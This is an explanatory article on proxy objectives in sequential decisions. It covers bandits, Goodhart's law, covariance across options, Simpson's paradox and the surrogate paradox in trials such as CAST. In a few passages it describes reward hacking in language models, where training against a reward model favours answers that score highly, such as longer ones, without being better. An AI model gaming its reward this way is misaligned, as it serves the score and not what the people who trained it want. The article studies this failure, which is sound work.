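# Proxy objectives in sequential decisions: when optimising a score worsens the true outcome

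## Choosing repeatedly by a score that stands in for the goal

A proxy objective is a measurable score that a person, firm or learning algorithm tries to raise in place of the outcome that matters, usually because that outcome arrives late or goes unobserved. For example, an online marketplace may send each user one of five push messages (short notices on a phone's screen) to get them to buy something. Purchases may come weeks later, but clicks come the same day, so the software that picks the next user's message learns from clicks. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. The practice is much older than push messages. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) gives the examples of schools that care about education but measure test scores, and people who care about their health but count their steps.

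In the marketplace example, each message is an option, or arm, and one user receiving one message is a unit. The click is the proxy, also called the proxy reward or surrogate, and the purchase is the true outcome, or true reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "send everyone the third message" or "send new users the first message nine times in ten, and otherwise pick at random". Regret is the total true outcome lost over all rounds, compared with always choosing the best option. If the best message brings three purchases per hundred sends and the marketplace keeps sending one that brings two, regret grows by one purchase per hundred sends.

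Neth distinguishes several ways in which a proxy can differ from the value it stands for. It may count only some of the features that matter, count all of them with the wrong weights, or measure something else that people believe to be correlated with the goal. Clicks are a proxy of the last kind, since a click in itself is of no use to the marketplace. Using a proxy can still be reasonable. A marketplace that waited for purchases before each adjustment would learn almost nothing in a season, and Neth grants that proxies let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure.

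### Bandits, contextual bandits and decision processes

A repeated choice in which the chooser sees only the chosen option's result is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces its study back to a 1933 paper by Thompson. In each round the learner picks one option and receives a reward drawn from that option's distribution, whose average it does not know at the start. What the other options would have brought, it never finds out. It therefore has to divide its rounds between exploration, trying options whose value is uncertain, and exploitation, choosing the one that looks best so far. *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits* (2024) gives the usual definition of regret after T rounds:

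R(T) = Σ [μ(b) − μ(aₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T,

where μ(b) is the average reward of the best option b and μ(aₜ) that of the option chosen in round t.

In this definition, the reward that the learner observes has the same average μ that enters the regret, so a learner that collects more reward also reduces its regret. In the marketplace, the learner observes clicks, but the regret counts purchases. An algorithm may meet the theory's standard by bringing its regret in clicks close to zero per round, and still lose purchases in every round.

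In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some features of the unit before it chooses, such as whether the user has bought before. *Online Learning* (2018) defines a policy as a map from contexts to options, and regret compares the learner's choices with the best policy in a given set instead of the best single option. This matters because a message that suits regular customers may put off newcomers, in which case no single message is best for both.

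Both kinds of bandit leave out how today's choice affects tomorrow's situation, which is a large omission for push messages. In *Should I send this notification?*, a paper about Twitter, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that too many or irrelevant notifications may annoy users into switching them off, while a system that considers only the immediate response will always choose to send. A Markov decision process includes these later effects. It consists of a set of states (say, whether the user still allows notifications, and how many came this week), a set of actions, the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state, a starting distribution, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so the return of a sequence of steps is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts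 for about a third as much as an immediate one. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this framework in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, where reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high expected return. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state.

For language models, the proxy is often itself a trained model. Developers collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, then fit a reward model that predicts those judgements by giving each answer a single score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this score stands in for what people want from an answer, and how further training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly.

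### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for the problem with proxies, comes from monetary policy. In May 1971 the Bank of England published a consultative document, Competition and Credit Control, which proposed replacing direct controls on banks with market methods of steering credit, notably interest rates and dealings in government debt. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank, recounts this in *Competition and Credit Control* (2014). Steering credit this way is easier if the quantity of money has a stable relationship with income, prices and interest rates, and the Bank's economists had estimated relationships that looked stable enough to guide policy.

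The estimated relationships did not stay steady. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Graham Hacche, 1974) compared forecasts from equations fitted to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 with the outcomes in the next ten quarters. The equation for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, forecast too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them it missed by more than twice its standard error. The equation for narrow money did better. Hacche attributed much of the failure to the 1971 banking reform. Banks had begun to compete for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit in their own names, which made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold than it had been in the period used to fit the equations.

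Goodhart generalised from this kind of experience at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, remarking that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a short retrospective, *Goodhart's law*, online since 2018, he recalls that central banks had tended to target whichever measure of money had so far tracked national income most closely. These relationships could be expected to loosen somewhat in the years of the oil shock, but he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the very measures the authorities had picked. He also calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis, unlike the Lucas critique, the argument that a change in the method of control changes the behaviour of the people under control.

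The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is later and comes from outside economics. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, where she drew on a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. Her version applies to exam results and citation counts as readily as to money, but it is vaguer because it does not distinguish between two ways a measure can fail. The measure can lose its connection with the goal, in which case a chooser who relies on it does no better than chance. Or it can come to favour the options that are worst for the goal, in which case the chooser would do better to choose at random.

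### Four ways in which a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to make Goodhart's law more exact in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They use "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants, which Garrabrant had first described in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

The regressional variant requires only an imperfect score. Whoever selects for the proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal, so the message with the most clicks this week is probably good but also lucky, and its true value is probably a little below its score. This does little harm by itself. Suppose the messages' true values are normally distributed around a common average with variance v, and the score adds independent, normally distributed noise with variance n. The best estimate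 of a message's true value then lies a fraction v/(v + n) of the way from the average to its score. More noise makes this fraction smaller but never negative, so the message with the top score still has the highest expected true value. If the noise differs between messages, for example because one has had few sends, the chooser must discount the noisier score more heavily, which may change the order. Garrabrant accordingly calls this variant the most benign of the four, and also the hardest to avoid.

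The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches scores far outside the range in which people observed the relationship between the score and the goal. Suppose that among ordinary messages, more urgent ones bring both more clicks and more purchases, but the most urgent message is a false alarm about the user's account, which nearly everybody opens and nobody buys from. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The relationship may always have been more complicated than the simple curve fitted to ordinary cases, or a different mechanism may take over at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the extremal variant to extrapolation and the regressional variant to interpolation, and adds that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

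In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Users who already intend to buy both click more and buy more, but a bigger button raises clicks without changing that intention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to score length, and training against it will then produce longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant's test for this variant is whether the problem disappears when one only selects cases that already have a high proxy value, without intervening to raise it. He doubted that the variant mattered much for AI, because most AI systems did not act in the sort of environment where it arises. A bandit algorithm does, because every message it sends is an intervention, whereas the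 marketplace's record of who clicked and who bought is only an observation.

The adversarial variant involves other people who have their own aims. If sellers write the messages and learn that clicks decide which message is sent, they will write for clicks. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect in this variant. It is named after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

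*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use, and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection looks historically right, since bad luck in choosing M3 would not explain eight large misses in the same direction. Garrabrant names the adversarial variant as the main mechanism behind the original law, but Hacche's account supports that only loosely, because he describes the banks as competing for deposits under new rules, not as gaming a target. The causal variant, or a change of mechanism, fits at least as well. The scheme also has a more practical gap for repeated choice. Its definition concerns a relationship that held and then collapsed, but a score can rank the options wrongly before anyone has optimised anything.

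### Noise, delay and misalignment

People who distrust a proxy may have any of three complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

A noisy proxy is right on average. Suppose each message earns clicks in proportion to the purchases it will eventually bring, apart from chance. After a hundred sends, a learner may still rank the messages wrongly. But the error in an average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sends, so a learner that keeps exploring will rank them correctly, though noise makes this take longer.

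A delayed outcome gives correct information, but late. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) cites an analysis of data from the advertising company Criteo in which, on average, only 35% of conversions (purchases or similar acts) came within the first hour, and about 13% were traced to an advertisement more than two weeks old. The paper separates the case in which every conversion eventually arrives from the case in which the system stops counting after a fixed window. In the first case, waiting is enough. In the second, the early count ranks the messages correctly if the same share of purchases falls inside the window for every message. If one message prompts quick purchases and another slow ones, the early count can favour the wrong message.

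A misaligned proxy ranks the options in the wrong order. For example, a message that promises a surprise might bring twenty clicks and two purchases per hundred sends, while one that states a price brings ten clicks and three purchases. As long as the learner counts clicks, more data only strengthens its preference for the first message. The records may not reveal the problem, because under each message the users who click can still be the ones who buy. Misalignment in this sense has little to do with numerical accuracy. Clicks could outnumber purchases fifty to one and do no damage if they ranked the messages correctly. A learner that settles on a single message needs only the best message to be ranked first, while a contextual bandit needs this for each kind of user. Wang and colleagues similarly define reward misspecification as a failure to preserve the ordering that the true objective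 induces.

This section is about misalignment between the proxy and the goal, and covers noise and delay only where they make misalignment harder to detect. Karwowski and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe to maximise without constraint, and remark that reinforcement learning largely lacks rigorous answers. Correlation with the goal is not enough. In a marketplace, users who click more may also buy more, even if the message that gets the most clicks is the worst for purchases. Whether a proxy is safe to optimise depends on the kind of correlation and the population it holds over, which could be individual users, the available messages, or the situations a policy will bring about once it has learned to maximise the score.

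## Correlation among cases and correlation across options

A marketplace with a year of records can correlate clicks with purchases in two ways. It can treat each user as a data point, or treat each message as a data point and compare the messages' average clicks with their average purchases. The two correlations may differ in size and even in sign, and only the one across messages is relevant to choosing which message to send.

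### Splitting the covariance

Let A be the option a unit receives, P its proxy score and Y its true outcome. Among units that receive option a, the average proxy score is p(a) and the average true outcome is y(a).

The unit-level correlation is Cov(P, Y) divided by √(Var(P)·Var(Y)), computed over all units regardless of option. The within-option correlation compares only units that received the same option. It is the average within-option covariance of P and Y, divided by the square root of the product of their average within-option variances. The option-level correlation is the correlation between p(A) and y(A), with one data point per option. Analysts may weight each option by its share of the units or weight all options equally. With few options, they often use Spearman's correlation, which replaces the averages with their ranks.

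A short derivation connects the three. By definition, Cov(P, Y) = E[PY] − E[P]·E[Y]. Inside a single option, E[PY | A = a] = Cov(P, Y | A = a) + p(a)·y(a). Averaging this over the options gives E[PY] = E[Cov(P, Y | A)] + E[p(A)·y(A)]. Since E[P] is the average of p(A) and E[Y] the average of y(A), subtracting E[P]·E[Y] leaves

Cov(P, Y) = E[Cov(P, Y | A)] + Cov(p(A), y(A)).

The law of total covariance splits the covariance between score and outcome into two parts that add up to the total. The within-option part is the average covariance among units given the same option. The between-option part is the covariance between the options' average scores and their average outcomes.

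In the previous section's example, the surprise message brought twenty clicks and two purchases per hundred sends, and the price message brought ten clicks and three purchases. Suppose the marketplace sends them equally often and every buyer clicks first. The covariance of clicking and buying is then 0.02 − 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.016 under the surprise message and 0.03 − 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.027 under the price message, so the within-option part is their average, 0.0215. The between-option part is negative, at −0.00025, but the within-option part is 86 times as large in magnitude, so the unit-level correlation is still +0.38.

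A chooser that compares averages never uses the within-option covariance. If a policy sends message a with probability π(a), its expected clicks are Σ π(a)·p(a) and its expected purchases are Σ π(a)·y(a), and neither sum includes the within-option covariance. Randomly shuffling the click records among everyone who received the price message would destroy the correlation between clicking and buying within that message. But the message's average clicks would stay the same, so the learner would make the same choice and the marketplace would sell as much as before.

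The between-option part, in contrast, measures the initial effect of favouring high scores on the average true outcome. Suppose the chooser multiplies each option's current share by exp(β·p(a)) and rescales the shares to add up to one, so that a larger β means a stronger preference for high scores. As β rises from zero, the average true outcome initially changes at a rate of exactly Cov(p(A), y(A)). If this covariance is negative, even a slight preference for high scores lowers the average true outcome.

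All this assumes that the chooser knows the true averages. When the averages are estimated, their covariance across options also includes some of the covariance within options. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows this for experiments that each split n users between two groups. The covariance of the estimated effects across experiments is, on average, the covariance of the true effects plus 4/n times the average covariance among users in the same group.

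### Three options with a fixed bias

A small example shows how far the two correlations can differ. A chooser has used three options equally often. Within each option, the true outcome has variance 1, and the proxy equals the true outcome plus a bias shared by every unit receiving that option.

| Option | Average true outcome | Bias | Average proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
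| 3 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Within each option the bias is constant, so the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of 1. Their within-option covariance is also 1. The between-option covariance is [(−0.2)(0.2) + 0 + (0.2)(−0.2)]/3, or about −0.027, so the total covariance is 0.973. The proxy and the outcome each have a total variance of 1 + 0.08/3, or about 1.027. The unit-level correlation is therefore 0.973/1.027, or about 0.95.

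The option-level correlation is −1, so the proxy ranks the options in the reverse of their true order. A learner that maximises the proxy settles on option 3, which has an average outcome of −0.2. Choosing at random would give an average of 0, and the best option would give +0.2, so the learner's regret grows by 0.4 with every unit.

The unit-level correlation can be high because the options differ little compared with the units. Only 2.6% of the variance in either quantity lies between options. Suppose the true averages are +d, 0 and −d, and the average proxies are −d, 0 and +d. The total covariance is then 1 − 2d²/3, so the unit-level correlation would turn negative, and serve as a warning, only if d exceeded 1.22. The best and worst options would then have to be almost two and a half within-option standard deviations apart, and a marketplace could easily notice differences that large between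 its messages without an algorithm.

The correlation also depends on how often each option is used. If the learner follows the proxy and moves 90% of units to option 3, the worst option, leaving 5% on each of the others, the unit-level correlation rises from 0.95 to 0.98 because there is less variation between options to lower it. The proxy therefore looks more reliable after the learner has used it to make outcomes worse for most units.

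A pooled regression hides the problem in the same way. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* shows that the slope from a regression over all individuals is an average of the within-group and between-group slopes, weighted by the shares of the predictor's variance that lie within and between groups. In the example, the slope of outcome on proxy is 1 within options and −1 between options, so the pooled slope is 0.974 − 0.026 = 0.948, and the only sign of the reversal is that this is 0.052 below 1.

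Lee and colleagues simulated a noisier version of this problem. The options' true success rates were evenly spaced from 0.10 to 0.30, and the proxy was the outcome plus noise plus a bias that favoured the worse options. The unit-level rank correlation was +0.77, the option-level correlation was −1.0, and maximising the proxy produced 50% less of the true outcome than choosing at random. In a control run, the bias favoured the better options, and maximising the proxy selected the best one. The unit-level correlation in that run was +0.80, so this measure barely distinguished the two proxies.

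### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

Statisticians have known for more than a century that groups and individuals can show opposite patterns. Neither of the two best-known names for this quite fits the proxy problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the paradox as an association in a population that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides the population into subpopulations. It credits Pearson (1899) and Yule (1903) with first pointing this out, though the name comes from a 1951 paper by Simpson. In one example, each person scores slightly lower on an IQ test after drinking more coffee, but across all the measurements, drinking more coffee is associated with higher scores, because educated people both drink more coffee and score higher.

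In Simpson's paradox, the pooled association has the opposite sign from the associations inside the groups. In the three-option example both are positive, at 0.95 pooled and 1 within each option. The conflict there is between the within-option part and the between-option part, which is too small to affect the sign of the total. A Simpson reversal requires the differences between groups to outweigh the association inside them, but a proxy can mislead a chooser even when those differences are tiny. Some Simpson reversals would even be good for the marketplace. If clickers bought less than non-clickers under every message but the pooled correlation were positive, the between-option part would have to be positive, so messages with more clicks would tend to sell more.

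Random assignment can also help prevent a Simpson reversal, but it does not make a proxy reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, a treatment cannot show a Simpson reversal across the sexes if equal proportions of men and women receive it. A marketplace that assigns its messages at random does not randomise clicks, its proxy, so a message that attracts clicks without creating buyers will do so even in a perfect experiment, for causal reasons covered in the next section.

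The ecological fallacy is closer, but it goes in the other direction, from groups to individuals. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations among persons with correlations among regions. Of the foreign-born aged ten and over, 9.9% were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, which gives a correlation of +0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. Across the nine census divisions, however, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.619. Someone with only the regional figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. Robinson was criticising sociologists who used regional correlations in place of individual ones they did not have.

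Robinson's formula is the covariance decomposition in terms of correlations. Solved for the unit-level correlation r, it reads

r = r_b·η_P·η_Y + r_w·√(1 − η_P²)·√(1 − η_Y²),

where r_b is the correlation between group averages, r_w the correlation within groups, and η_P² and η_Y² the shares of the variance of P and Y that lie between groups. Fixing r at a high positive value does not fix the sign of r_b, especially when the η's are small.

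A marketplace that uses a correlation among its users to draw conclusions about its messages makes Robinson's error in reverse. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* calls it the "atomistic fallacy" to analyse individuals and then draw conclusions about groups. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, argue that epidemiologists have worried too much about inferring from groups to individuals and too little about the reverse. Cyclists who wear helmets may be more careful people, so comparing wearers with non-wearers mixes the effect of helmets with the effect of caution. A law that makes helmets compulsory changes how many people wear them, probably without changing how careful they are, so comparing the population before and after the law can give better evidence of what helmets do. Randomly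 assigning messages to users is better still, because the groups then differ only by message and by chance. The marketplace can then learn how each message affects purchases, which is all it needs to choose between them, even if it does not learn what effect a click has.

The unit-level correlation may still be useful evidence when nothing better is available. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, examined how well the effects on 69 candidate proxies tracked the effects on a long-term goal in an archive of 262 online experiments. He estimated the two effects on separate halves of each experiment's customers so that shared sampling error could not create agreement. Proxies more strongly correlated with the goal among customers also tended to track it better across experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Provenzano notes that earlier work had expected the opposite, because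 good outcomes go together among users while design changes often trade one for another, as clickbait does. However, the result describes a tendency across many proxies in one archive, and an individual proxy could still have a strong unit-level correlation and rank the options backwards.

### Ten options and the limits of one number

Checking the correlation across options is an obvious improvement, and people who select metrics for online experiments do something similar. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) defines a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated treatment effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) measures how well a short-term metric and the long-term goal agree in direction across experiments, and mentions Spearman's correlation as one possible measure. But a positive correlation across options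 does not guarantee a good choice either.

Suppose ten options have true ranks from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), and their true ranks are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 1 when listed from lowest to highest proxy score. The proxy rank differs from the true rank by one for the first nine options and by nine for the last, so the squared differences add up to 9 + 81 = 90. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × 90/(10 × 99), or about +0.45. A learner that maximises the proxy picks the worst option, even though the proxy orders the other nine correctly.

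Now suppose the true ranks, again in rising order of proxy score, are 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 10. The squared differences add up to 240 and the correlation is −0.45. This proxy puts the nine worst options in reverse order, but it still picks the best one.

If a learner ends up with a single option, its result depends on the true value of the option with the highest average proxy score. The correlation summarises the whole list, and it becomes less informative about that one option as the list grows. With n options, the correlation can be as high as 1 − 6/(n + 1) even when the learner picks the worst one, which is 0.94 for a hundred options. For five options this maximum is zero, so if there are no ties, a positive correlation rules out the worst choice but not the second worst. For example, if the true ranks are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2 in order of increasing proxy score, with 1 the worst,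 the correlation is +0.4 and the learner picks the second-worst option.

Lee and colleagues describe a push-message system in which a same-day signal and purchases within thirty days had an option-level correlation of about −0.8 across five messages. With five options and no ties, this value is possible only if the message that scored highest on the signal was one of the two worst sellers. But the estimate had a wide confidence interval, and the paper treats it as a warning sign rather than a finding.

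The correlation is more informative about choosers that do not always take the option with the highest proxy score. In the +0.45 example, if each option's payoff equals its true rank, picking at random among all ten options gives an average of 5.5. Picking at random among the five with the highest proxy scores raises the average to 7, so a moderate preference for high scores helps, as the positive correlation suggests. Restricting the choice to the top two lowers the average to 5.5 again, and always taking the top one gives 1, the worst possible payoff.

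### When the order reverses for some users only

For a contextual bandit, the same test applies to each kind of user separately. If x stands for the features the learner sees, the relevant averages are p(a, x) and y(a, x), and what decides is the true value, for each x, of the option with the highest p(a, x). A proxy can identify the best message for users as a whole and still choose wrongly for some of them, as in this example with clicks and purchases per hundred sends:

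| Users | Share | Message 1: clicks | Message 1: purchases | Message 2: clicks | Message 2: purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 70% | 20 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Newcomers | 30% | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| All users | 100% | 15.5 | 4.8 | 10 | 3.1 |

Message 1 produces more purchases in both groups. A simple bandit that optimises clicks sends it to everybody and gets 4.8 purchases per hundred. A contextual bandit sends newcomers message 2, because they click on it more, and gets 4.5. The extra information lowers sales because it lets the bandit optimise clicks separately for newcomers, the one group in which the message with more clicks produces fewer purchases.

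*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) gives a similar example from video services, where longer watch time may predict that new users will stay but signal fatigue among heavy users. Amudala calls this an instance of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term more strictly, requiring the association to reverse in all the subpopulations, and by that usage the example is an interaction.

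It is hard to tell from Amudala's figures how common such partial reversals are. He simulated 50 experiments from advertising data and 30 from a video platform, and counted how often the proxy's effect in a segment of users had the opposite sign to the overall effect on the long-term outcome. The rate was 13% in advertising and 68% in video, while decisions based on the proxy agreed with the true outcome in 100% and 97% of experiments. But his measure does not compare the proxy with the outcome in the same segment, so a segment where both fell would count as a failure of the proxy when the overall outcome rose. The high agreement is not very informative either, because the treatment improved the long-term outcome in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video experiments, so launching every treatment would have done equally well.

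An option-level correlation that averages over all users can miss the contextual problem entirely. In another simulation by Lee and colleagues, each of five user groups had a different best message, which succeeded 40% of the time, while the other messages succeeded 15% of the time. Every message averaged 20% over all users, so the averages had no ranking for a proxy to match. Yet matching messages to groups doubled the success rate over random choice.

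Their experiment with public data on forest cover shows the same weakness in a less artificial setting. The options were seven types of forest, the true outcome was naming the right type for a patch of land, and the proxy was a classifier's confidence. When the researchers trained the classifier with increasing weight on rare types, a common correction for unbalanced data, its confidence shifted towards types that were seldom right. With moderately strong reweighting, choosing the type with the highest confidence was 27% less accurate than always naming the most common type. Yet the unit-level correlation was still +0.32. The option-level correlation, which the paper recommends as the safeguard, was +0.21 and turned negative only at the next setting. Catching the problem earlier would require comparing the true accuracy of the confidence-maximising policy with that of always naming the most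 common type.

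## The surrogate paradox: how an option can raise the proxy and harm the outcome

A correlation among users does not show which message sells best, and causal knowledge can also mislead. A message can reduce purchases even if it causes more clicks and clicks cause purchases. Medical statisticians have shown that the same problem can arise in trials when a proxy, which they call a surrogate endpoint, replaces the outcome of interest. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named it the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*.

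Their definition uses average causal effects. The average causal effect of a change is the difference between a unit's result with the change and its result without it, averaged over all units. The paradox occurs when switching from option 0 to option 1 raises the proxy on average, and raising the proxy raises the true outcome on average, but the switch lowers the true outcome on average. The signs of the first two effects therefore do not determine the sign of the third.

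Some papers, such as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, use a weaker definition, in which the proxy need only be associated with a better outcome. The weaker definition better fits a marketplace, whose operator can see that clickers buy more but rarely knows the effect of the click itself. Under either definition, the correlation between proxy and outcome across the two options is −1.

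### Three causal routes

The surrogate paradox arises most simply when the proxy and the outcome share a cause. Suppose half of a marketplace's customers are loyal and half are occasional. Loyal customers open more notifications and also buy more, but each additional notification a customer opens per week annoys them enough that they make 0.5 fewer purchases per year. A new style of message that gets everyone to open two more per week therefore reduces purchases by one per customer per year.

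| Customers | Opens per week, old style | Purchases per year, old style | Opens per week, new style | Purchases per year, new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Loyal | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Under each style, the customers who open more also buy more, and if half of each group receives each style, the unit-level correlation between opens and purchases is +0.55. But every customer makes one fewer purchase under the new style. This example meets only the weaker definition, because opening notifications reduces purchases. If each open instead raised purchases by the same amount for everyone, and the style affected purchases only through opens, the new style would increase purchases whatever the common causes of opens and purchases were.

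Cancer research offers a possible case of this kind. According to *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours do not. Yet across 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors (drugs that help the immune system attack tumours), the correlation between the effect on tumour response and the effect on survival was only 0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89. Patients with less aggressive cancers might be more likely to respond and also live longer anyway, so responders would outlive non-responders even if the drugs that shrank more tumours did not extend survival more.

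The paradox can also arise because an option affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the proxy. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* illustrates this with causal diagrams. In the ideal case the only path is

option → proxy → outcome,

but there may also be a direct arrow, option → outcome. When the effects are constant and additive, the total effect is the option's effect on the proxy times the proxy's effect on the outcome, plus the direct effect. Suppose an alarming message brings ten more clicks per hundred sends, and one in ten of these clicks leads to a purchase. That adds one purchase. If the message also leads some users to switch off notifications, at a cost of two purchases, the total effect is a loss of one. Chemotherapy has a similar bypass, as Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, point out. Researchers may use a cancer's progression after six months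 as a surrogate for survival, but the treatment can also shorten life by damaging the heart, kidneys or lungs.

The remaining route needs no bypass. VanderWeele (2013) pointed out that the option may raise the proxy in different people from those for whom the proxy improves the outcome. In the earlier example, the price message gets ten clicks and three purchases per hundred users, and the surprise message gets twenty and two. Suppose three users in every hundred will buy if they click, and the rest never buy. All three click on the price message, along with seven users who never buy. Only two of them click on the surprise message, along with 18 users who never buy. Switching to the surprise message therefore raises clicks by ten per hundred users but lowers purchases by one, even though clicking has a positive average effect on purchases and harms nobody.

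For a yes-or-no proxy without a bypass, the option's average effect on the outcome equals its average effect on the proxy times the proxy's average effect on the outcome, plus the covariance of those two effects across people. Here the product is 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003 and the covariance is −0.013, so the average effect on the outcome is −0.01. The covariance is negative because the one person who doesn't click because of the surprise message would otherwise have bought.

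In this example, the user's type is also a common cause of clicks and purchases. *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* (Ju and Geng, 2010) attributes the paradox to unobserved confounders, meaning unmeasured common causes. But a proxy with more than two levels can produce the paradox even without them. Suppose users who view no product pages never buy, those who view one page buy 9% of the time, and those who view ten buy 10% of the time. One message leads every user to view one page. Another leads a random half to view none and the other half to view ten. The second message raises average page views from one to five but lowers purchases from nine to five per hundred users, even though viewing more pages never reduces anyone's chance of buying.

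### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known real case comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, many patients have premature ventricular complexes, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this reduces deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial's patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature complexes per hour on a portable recorder.

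Before randomising anyone, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient and used the recorder to check whether the extra beats had diminished. By the end of March 1989, they had recruited 2,309 patients and found a drug that worked by this measure for 1,727 of them (75%). They randomly assigned only these patients to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. This made the trial a favourable test of the proxy, because the drug had already suppressed the extra beats of everyone assigned to take it.

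The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The difference is almost five additional deaths per hundred patients in less than a year. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo, and concludes that doctors should not use either drug after a heart attack for patients with few or no symptoms from such beats. Deaths from heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as frequent on the drugs as on placebo.

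CAST meets the weaker definition of the paradox, but may not meet Chen and colleagues' definition. The trial did not vary the extra beats independently of the drugs, so we cannot tell from it whether suppressing them is good in itself. The beats may be mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case the damage would be a common cause of the beats and the deaths. The drugs probably also affected survival in some way other than through the beats. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the additional deaths to the drugs' action in hearts with scars and a poor blood supply. It adds that most patients joined soon after their heart attack, and that only 19% had had a blocked artery opened with a catheter and another 19% had had bypass surgery. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the result to kinds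 of heart disease that CAST had not studied. If so, the trial's finding of harm, like the earlier belief in the surrogate, may hold only for some patients.

### Prentice's criteria

Some researchers had defined a surrogate loosely, as a measure that correlated well enough with the true endpoint. In the year of CAST's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989). He required that a test of whether the treatments differ in the surrogate also be a valid test of whether they differ in the true endpoint.

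He turned this into two operational criteria. If λ is the rate at which patients die, or reach some other true endpoint, at a given time, the main criterion is

λ(time; surrogate history, treatment) = λ(time; surrogate history).

The main criterion is that once we know a patient's surrogate history, learning which treatment the patient received does not change the expected death rate. The second is that the surrogate history must carry some information about the death rate. A correlation between the surrogate and the death rate satisfies only the second criterion. In CAST, the main criterion would have required patients whose irregular heartbeats were equally suppressed to die at the same rate with the drugs as without them.

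Prentice used breast cancer screening to show why the main criterion is hard to meet. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer as a surrogate for deaths. The advanced category has to include nearly all dangerous cancers, because otherwise screening could change the death rate among women without an advanced diagnosis. It also has to be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk of death after an advanced diagnosis. Widening the category to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

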